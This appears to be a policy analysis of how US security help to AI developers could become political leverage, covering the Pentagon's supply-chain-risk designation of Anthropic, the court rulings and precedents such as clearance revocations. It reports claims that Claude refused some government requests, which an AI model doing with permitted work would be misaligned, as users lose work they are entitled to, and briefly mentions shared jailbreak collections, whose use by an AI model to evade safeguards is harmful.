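If an official quietly withholds a warning, he hurts the company but gives nobody a reason to behave differently. To influence anyone, he has to let the reason be known, perhaps through a remark at a meeting. He could also rely on a visible punishment in another area, such as the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and leave developers to wonder whether their briefings depend on good behaviour too.

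### What private and foreign help can replace

The argument that AI developers depend on government security help became stronger in December 2026. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so they remain vulnerable to the most capable states. The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic responded that more investment was needed and that protecting the most powerful models takes cooperation between government and industry.

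A developer could reduce its dependence on government security help by tightening access controls and handling research more strictly. These measures would make theft harder, but they could also slow development while rivals carry on.

How much substitutes can do matters a great deal, as the same invented figures show:

| Share of the help that substitutes replace | Value of the help at risk, per year | Cost of criticism at 20% | Cost of criticism at 60% |
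|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| Half | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Four-fifths | $40 million | $8 million | $24 million |

#### Former intelligence officers

OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, Constantin reports, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Such people know how a foreign service chooses and approaches a target. This is useful to a company that says people have used false identities to try to get jobs there and expects more to try.

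A former officer who joins a company cannot look at new intercepts, get a search warrant or lawfully pass on secrets he learned in the job. Officials can revoke any clearance he keeps. Much of his remaining value to the company comes from former colleagues who answer his calls, and they work for the government that the company may have annoyed.

#### Commercial threat intelligence

Developers can also buy information about threats from private intelligence firms such as Strider, whose chief executive told the Financial Times that Big Tech is now targeted "in the same way" as countries. These firms may search public and commercial records for an applicant's ties to a foreign state, or track the servers that hackers use. Large technology companies can do some of this for their partners. CSET gives the example of Microsoft, which works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity.

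A company can buy staff vetting from a private firm whatever it has said about the president, and can switch firms if the vetting is poor. But a private firm is no better placed than the employer to spot an engineer's secret arrangement with a foreign government if there is no record of it.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 covering vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Sharing is voluntary. The threat information can include details of likely attackers and the technical traces they leave, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, which adds that members have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum has also helped its members defend against distillation.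 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was sharing information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy models.

This sharing could replace much of what agencies tell companies about hackers, since an attacker who tries one developer will often try the next. It might also help a developer notice unequal treatment, if another member mentions an FBI briefing the developer never got. But members can share only what they have seen, and a company that has found a spy on its staff may not want its competitors to know. The companies are also unsure how much antitrust law allows them to share, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. The same article says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a dedicated information-sharing centre,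 partly to deal with distillation.

Sharing information is also not the same as responding to a break-in. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself describes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as tools with different purposes. A member with an intruder in its network still needs specialists, and it needs the police if it wants anyone arrested.

#### Allied governments

A developer with a London office can ask Britain's National Cyber Security Centre or National Protective Security Authority for advice. Both are capable agencies that do not answer to the White House. But British officers have no power to search a flat in San Francisco, and their best intelligence on a threat to an American company may have come from Washington. By long-standing convention, they would need permission from the service that supplied it before passing it on.

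Washington can also limit what American developers share with its allies. Before the September request about the AI Security Institute, the government had temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A similar order could make it hard for a British team to inspect the systems it was trying to protect. But cooperation has not stopped. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the British government says it still works closely with both companies.

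Together, the substitutes for government help probably provide more than half of its protection against ordinary hackers and careless staff, but much less than half against a foreign intelligence service that has spent a year cultivating one engineer.

### Why quiet delay is more likely than a complete cut-off

The government also loses if a developer it dislikes is robbed. Intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, which would harm many people besides the companies' shareholders. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a detailed warning about distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies and say they used proxy services and shared subscriptions to access American models.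 The listed targets include Claude, although the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time.

The advisory is good evidence that the dispute had not stopped agencies from describing threats to Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about private help, because it was public. The agencies could not have withheld it from one company, and it does not show whether they gave each developer equally good information about the accounts copying its own model.

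A complete cut-off is a poor threat because it can hurt the country more than the developer. In the invented example, withdrawing all help from a developer with private substitutes raises its yearly risk of theft from 6 to 8 per cent and costs it $100 million. If the theft would do the country $50 billion of damage, the cut-off costs the country an expected $1 billion a year. A developer might reasonably doubt that any government would carry out such a threat.

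A threat to give a developer a thinner security briefing is easier to believe than a threat to refuse help outright. If the thinner briefing raised the annual risk of theft by half a percentage point, the expected loss would be $25 million a year for the developer and $250 million for the country. That is still a bad bargain for the country, but the official responsible may not see it that way. The theft may never happen, or may come to light after he has left, and nobody could show that a fuller briefing would have prevented it. Developers are therefore likely to face late calls, vague bulletins and slow paperwork far more often than an open refusal.

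### Who decides which firms are members

Reserving help for a safety coalition would change who holds this power. Officials would no longer choose directly which companies to help, but someone would have to certify which companies were members in good standing. Whoever did this could then give or take away all the help at once.

Which firms get help could depend on whether agencies use the Forum's membership or the White House accord's signatories, though neither group was set up to decide who gets protection from spies. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its executive director told a House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). The accord also has six signatories, with Nvidia and xAI in place of Amazon and Microsoft. Using the Forum's list would leave out xAI, whose Grok models were among those that Chinese companies copied, while using the accord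 would leave out two of the largest cloud providers.

If officials did the certifying, a developer that had fallen out with the White House would face much the same people as before, and more would depend on a single decision. If the members did it, they could keep out a competitor or expel one that embarrassed them. An outside auditor would be more independent of both, but somebody would have to appoint and pay the auditor, and a commitment as loose as "adequate safeguards" would leave a lot to the auditor's judgement.

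One clear advantage of certification over the present system is that a developer the certifier rejected would know about it and could demand an explanation. At present, a developer can't do that when an agency doesn't call. Under certification, though, agencies would still decide how much to tell each member, so a developer could stay on the list and get a less detailed briefing than others.

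## Has a government used security powers against an AI developer?

In early 2026 the United States government declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to let the military use its models for two purposes. Officials relied on laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged products out of federal systems. One court has since found that the officials were punishing a critic, while another found that they were lawfully excluding a supplier whose terms they couldn't accept. The dispute was about what the government buys, so it is only indirect evidence about whether threat warnings and counterintelligence support could be used as political pressure.

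### The contract and the two restrictions

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. Intelligence and defence agencies began using its model, Claude, in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's final ruling on the merits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history.

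Military users had to accept a usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the use of data about Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with such data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary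 Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

By then Amodei was negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Amodei also published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

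Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a security risk or a necessity for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

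### 27 February and the days after

On 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Read literally, this ban covered even dealings unrelated to military work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

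Anthropic said that day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the finding. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company, "[p]er POTUS". Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. These were decisions about software, but they show how quickly one presidential post could change the behaviour of agencies that had no quarrel with the company. But Lin found that five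 agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken steps that she could not treat as final decisions, and Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against a few others, including the Federal Reserve Board.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. One was under section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, which lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other, made under section 3252 of Title 10, in Lin's trial court in San Francisco, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted.

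| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
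| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

#### The department's case

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely in wartime on an opaque product whose maker wanted a say in how soldiers used it. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a refusal could be far more serious during a military operation than in an office.

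The Justice Department called the continued use of Claude in Pentagon systems "an untenable security risk" and said Anthropic had no right to a contract, according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). The department also argued that ending direct purchases from Anthropic would not address the risk it posed as a subcontractor.

In court, government lawyers described a much narrower measure than Hegseth had announced, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The section 3252 designation would not even stop a contractor from using a general Claude licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

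#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered that it could not do what the Pentagon feared, because once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or read what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version first. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

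The government did not dispute the technical account. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. In a second declaration a week later he no longer made that claim, and instead discussed the danger of a tampered update. Anthropic could in principle hide something in an update, but as Lin pointed out, so could many other software suppliers.

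### How the California court ruled

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. In a four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign in the record that officials had distrusted the company before the dispute became public.

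The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because it depended on whether Anthropic accepted the terms, not on whether it stopped talking to reporters. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. She also noted that government lawyers now said they feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, which implied that signing would not have removed the risk. Her argument is strongest against the ban on all federal use and the order to contractors, since a disagreement about weapons does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. The evidence is more mixed on whether the Pentagon would have excluded Claude from its own systems anyway.

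Lin also held that the government had violated due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before the punishment took effect. Anthropic first saw the reasons for the designation during the lawsuit. If it had seen them earlier, it could have corrected the main technical mistake.

She held that a company does not become an "adversary" under section 3252 by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures would not work, but had not discussed any. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He said his office had taken over this work for AI, but the department had not amended the rule.

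Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to another supplier by lawful means, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

### How the D.C. Circuit ruled

The appeals court had shown more sympathy for the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic gave Lin a larger estimate of the harm, saying the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.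 The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach". The court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

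According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

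On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" will subvert a system, so Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an adversary. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", and the D.C. majority interpreted "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, the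 Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about whether Anthropic met the statute's definition.

The courts also treated similar facts differently. Lin saw the CDC's trouble as a commercial-version problem that Anthropic had helped fix, while the D.C. majority treated refusals as evidence of a continuing risk. Lin thought Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority considered any lapses in that process harmless because an earlier response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That may be true, since he had already announced his decision as final, but it is a poor reason to excuse him from hearing the company's response first.

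Finally, Lin was ruling on a designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The ban and the order were the most openly punitive measures, and the government barely defended part of them. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

The majority's reading still gives officials broad discretion, because software licences commonly limit what customers may do. Even on the majority's account of the facts, Hegseth used the threat of a security designation as leverage to obtain a contract term from a company, and then carried out the threat, whether or not the designation was also retaliation.

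### Since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump then opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models as a reason to exclude the company (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

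The government filed its own opposition to rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for predicting what the court will do in this one. Whichever side loses can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

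In California, Lin said in her August ruling that she would cancel the section 3252 designation and permanently bar the government from enforcing the February orders, and that a separate order would give the details. She refused to delay the injunction for even seven days. The government had earlier appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

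Anthropic's win in California did not restore its Pentagon business, because the D.C. ruling keeps Claude out of the military's systems and contractors' work for the military. Elsewhere in the government, Lin's ruling protects the company from the wider ban, though any agency may still lawfully choose another product.

### What rivals gained

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and told staff that officials disliked Anthropic because it favoured regulation and had not supported Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the military at nominal cost during the transition.

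If Amodei was right about the safeguards, OpenAI got the contract by accepting terms close to those Anthropic had refused. That would help the department by suggesting that officials had a commercial reason to treat the two companies differently. But Hegseth's post had promised a transition to a "more patriotic service", which sounds like a test of loyalty.

Rivals also gained customers outside the Pentagon. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. Defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. None of this proves that officials meant to help a particular competitor.

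Some employees of OpenAI and Google saw a danger to themselves and filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". Even a rival that gained a contract from the dispute could learn that refusing the Pentagon's terms was risky.

### Whether security cooperation continued

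Anthropic and the security agencies cooperated more in some areas during the dispute. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company had already briefed senior officials on Mythos and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic described as productive. News reports said the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. Lin cited this as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

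In these examples, though, Anthropic was helping the government. Lin's order does not cover threat warnings, counterintelligence support or help after a break-in, and neither lawsuit was about them. Agencies described threats to Claude in their public September advisory on distillation, but neither the advisory nor the court rulings would show whether Anthropic's private briefings had become vaguer.

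Anthropic could still have lost its facility clearance if the dispute ended the contracts that required one, but accounts of those contracts conflict. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. Neither source reports that DCSA withdrew the clearance.

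Agencies also had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because they wanted its Mythos model. A smaller developer that criticised the government in the same way but had no model the NSA wanted would have had less protection.

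## Have officials withdrawn security benefits from critics in other fields?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has suspended the security clearances of lawyers and former officials who opposed the president, and has removed bodyguards from several others. It did most of this openly and gave reasons. No public case shows officials withholding a threat warning from a company because it had criticised them, so clearances and bodyguards are the nearest precedents. Studies of other benefits that officials can grant or refuse, such as tariff exemptions and disaster aid, give some idea of how often politics affects these decisions.

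### The law firms

On 6 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm with about 2,500 employees. He told agencies to suspend the security clearances of everyone who worked there, pending a review of whether those clearances served the national interest, and to stop providing the firm with services such as secure rooms for classified work. Federal contractors had to disclose any business they did with the firm, and agencies had to end contracts it worked on, as far as the law allowed. Orders against three other firms soon followed. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders targeting law* describes the work or staff that made each firm a target.

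| Firm | Order signed | What drew the order |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March 2025 | Represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and hired the research firm behind the "Steele dossier" on Trump and Russia |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March 2025 | Employed Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election |
| WilmerHale | 27 March 2025 | Employed Robert Mueller, who led that investigation |
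| Susman Godfrey | 9 April 2025 | Represented Dominion Voting Systems in its defamation suit against Fox News |

In the Perkins Coie order, Trump accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity" and of racial discrimination against its staff and applicants, and concluded that its people should not have access to the nation's secrets. The government's best argument is that a president must be able to decide whom he trusts with secrets, and may reasonably distrust a firm that helped spread false allegations about him.

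The people who lost their clearances had done none of this. About 24 Perkins Coie employees held one, according to *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), in which Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the order. Two needed clearances as military reservists, and four were not lawyers. None had worked on the dossier, and the lawyers who had were no longer at the firm, having left long before. J. William Leonard, who oversaw the government's classification system under George W. Bush, gave expert evidence for the firms. In The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, he compares the suspensions to taking clearances from every registered Democrat or every registered Republican.

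Trump's order is an important precedent for AI developers. Written reasons and a hearing normally protect a contractor's employee, but the order avoided both by suspending a whole workforce's clearances at once, pending a review with no deadline. If he did the same to an AI developer, its security team could lose access to classified warnings that day.

Losing clearances was probably the smaller part of the threat to Perkins Coie, however. Its 15 largest clients brought in almost a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held federal contracts or subcontracts. Those clients had a reason to leave even if the firm kept its clearances. Anthropic faced a similar threat when Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with it.

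All four firms sued, and four trial judges ruled for them, finding the action unlawful. The Justice Department told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then reversed that decision within a day. Trump reportedly said he had never approved dropping them (Washington Examiner (2026), *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). The appeals court heard the case in May and had apparently still not ruled by 19 November, when the firms' lawyer was discussing a possible Supreme Court appeal (Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). By then the firms had been in litigation for 20 months.

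#### The firms that settled

Nine other firms made deals with the White House. Trump had signed an order against only one of them, Paul Weiss, and he withdrew it within a week after the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supports. The other eight made their deals before he had signed anything against them. Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader each pledged $100 million of free work, and Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman each pledged $125 million. The announced pledges from all nine firms total $940 million. The firms also made promises about hiring, including not to favour applicants by race.

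Nine firms settled, and the four that fought the orders in court have won every ruling so far. Although the orders were unlawful, they still worked on firms that employ some of the best litigators in the country and could judge their chances in court. Howell wrote that the published terms seemed "only to forestall, rather than eliminate" the threat of an order, so even the firms that settled may not be safe for long.

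The $940 million overstates what the deals cost the firms, because firms usually value free work at their normal fees and can spread it over years. It is weak evidence of how much the threat to clearances mattered, because the firms also feared losing clients, a federal investigation into their hiring and being shut out of government buildings. An AI developer's managers would have to weigh a similar set of risks if officials used security help together with contracts and investigations to apply pressure.

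The case of Covington & Burling comes closer to showing how much losing clearances alone matters to a firm. In February 2025 Trump issued a memorandum, mainly about clearances, that suspended them at the firm because it had represented Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* mentions the memorandum in its account of the appeal. Covington neither sued, as four firms did, nor made a deal, as nine did. A large firm could apparently live with losing some clearances, at least when the rest of its business was safe. An AI developer might find that harder, because classified warnings protect its main asset, while a law firm mostly needs clearances to serve a few clients.

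### Mark Zaid and the lists of names

In March 2025 Trump issued a memorandum revoking the security clearances of 15 people on the grounds that keeping them was "no longer in the national interest". One was Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers. In 2019 one of his clients made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The others included Joe Biden, the former deputy attorney general Lisa Monaco and New York's attorney general, Letitia James (Cappelletti (2025), in *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*).

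Most of the people on that list could do without a clearance, but Zaid needed his to represent clients whose cases involve classified information. In December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, barred the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid, who got his access back in January 2026 after about ten months without it. Ali left agencies free to revoke the clearance through their normal procedures for reasons unrelated to the memorandum.

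A developer whose security chief lost a clearance would struggle to wait ten months for a court to restore it, because spies could steal files in the meantime and winning would not undo the theft.

The administration continued to revoke clearances while Zaid's case was in court. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, published the names of 37 current and former national security officials who would lose theirs.

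The most recent dispute is harder to judge. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, had lost his clearance, saying he had given a media outlet classified information about Air Force One's capabilities. Kendall had told newspapers he was worried about how quickly the government had adapted a jet donated by Qatar for the president. He denies revealing anything classified and says his criticism of Trump may be the real reason, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Zaid, who now represents him, says the Pentagon has not told Kendall what he is supposed to have disclosed, and that its only communication was a social media post.

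If Kendall did disclose secrets, revoking his clearance was an ordinary security decision. Officials of any party would accept the kind of reason the Pentagon gave, whereas Trump's memorandum on Zaid gave no specific reason. A critic who loses a clearance over an alleged leak will find it harder to argue that the decision was political than one who appears on a list of the president's opponents, even if the motive is the same.

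### Chris Krebs and his employer

The closest precedent for an AI developer involves a private security company. Trump appointed Chris Krebs as the first director of CISA in 2018 and dismissed him in November 2020, after Krebs said publicly that the presidential election was secure.

On 9 April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his time at CISA. In the memorandum he called Krebs a "significant bad-faith actor" who had abused his authority, as quoted in CNBC's *Former cybersecurity agency chief Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump targets him*. He accused Krebs of baselessly denying that the 2020 election was "rigged and stolen". He also wanted investigators to look for conduct by Krebs or CISA that conflicted with his administration's commitment to free speech, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The administration holds that CISA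 helped censor lawful opinions under Krebs. That would be a fair subject for an investigation if true, but Trump treated it as settled in the memorandum before the investigation began.

By then Krebs was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company with federal contracts. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs", including SentinelOne, pending agency reviews, SC Media UK reports. SentinelOne's employees had their clearances suspended because the company had hired Krebs.

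SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. It promised to cooperate with the review and called the White House a "crucial collaborator", but did not defend Krebs in the statement. A week later Krebs resigned, telling colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's". He told the Wall Street Journal that the government was punishing dissent by going after "corporate interests and corporate relationships", according to TechCrunch's *Former CISA director Chris Krebs vows to fight back*.

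The direct loss to SentinelOne was fewer than ten suspended clearances, and Krebs left the company within seven days. He says he chose to go, and there is no public evidence that SentinelOne asked him to. Either way, the memorandum penalized his colleagues, and his departure might end the penalty.

CTech's *Trump targets SentinelOne over ex-cyber chief, and the industry goes silent* reports that other cybersecurity companies mostly kept quiet. Some may have been afraid of the White House, but their silence is weak evidence of fear because companies rarely speak up for a competitor even when it is safe to do so.

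AI developers are exposed in the same way because they hire former officials to protect themselves from spies, and some of those people served under presidents whom a later president dislikes. A developer could suffer more than SentinelOne did. If the government revokes a company officer's clearance, the company may lose its eligibility for classified work, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. A developer that supplies models to intelligence agencies may also have far more than ten cleared employees.

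### Bodyguards

The closest precedent for losing counterintelligence support is the withdrawal of protective details, because in both cases the state stops defending someone against a foreign government. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump ended government protection for three officials from his first term: John Bolton, his former national security adviser; Mike Pompeo, his former secretary of state; and Brian Hook, Pompeo's envoy on Iran. All three had faced threats from Iran after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. In 2022 the Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder Bolton.

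Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser during the Covid pandemic, and General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lost their protection the same month. Trump later ended Secret Service protection for two of Biden's adult children and for Kamala Harris. Former vice presidents get six months of protection by law, and Trump cancelled an extra year that Biden had granted Harris.

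Trump said that people should not expect guards for life because they once worked for the government, and that these people had made enough money to hire their own. The Pentagon gave a different reason for Milley, saying that he had undermined the chain of command. Trump's reason has some merit, since protection is expensive and somebody has to decide when it ends. Revenge also does not easily explain Pompeo's case, because he had endorsed Trump in 2024. But officials published no finding that the Iranian threat had fallen, and the Pentagon's reason for Milley concerned his conduct in office, not his safety.

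These decisions weaken the argument that officials would not leave an AI developer that criticized them exposed to foreign spies, since the country would share the loss. If Iran had murdered a former national security adviser on American soil, it would have been a national crisis, and the administration accepted some added risk of that.

Bolton's case is only partly comparable to an AI developer's. He knew at once that his guards were gone, and he could pay for others. The agencies also still have a duty to warn him of threats to his life, so a critic without guards may have a stronger claim to a warning than a developer does.

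### Other presidents and other countries

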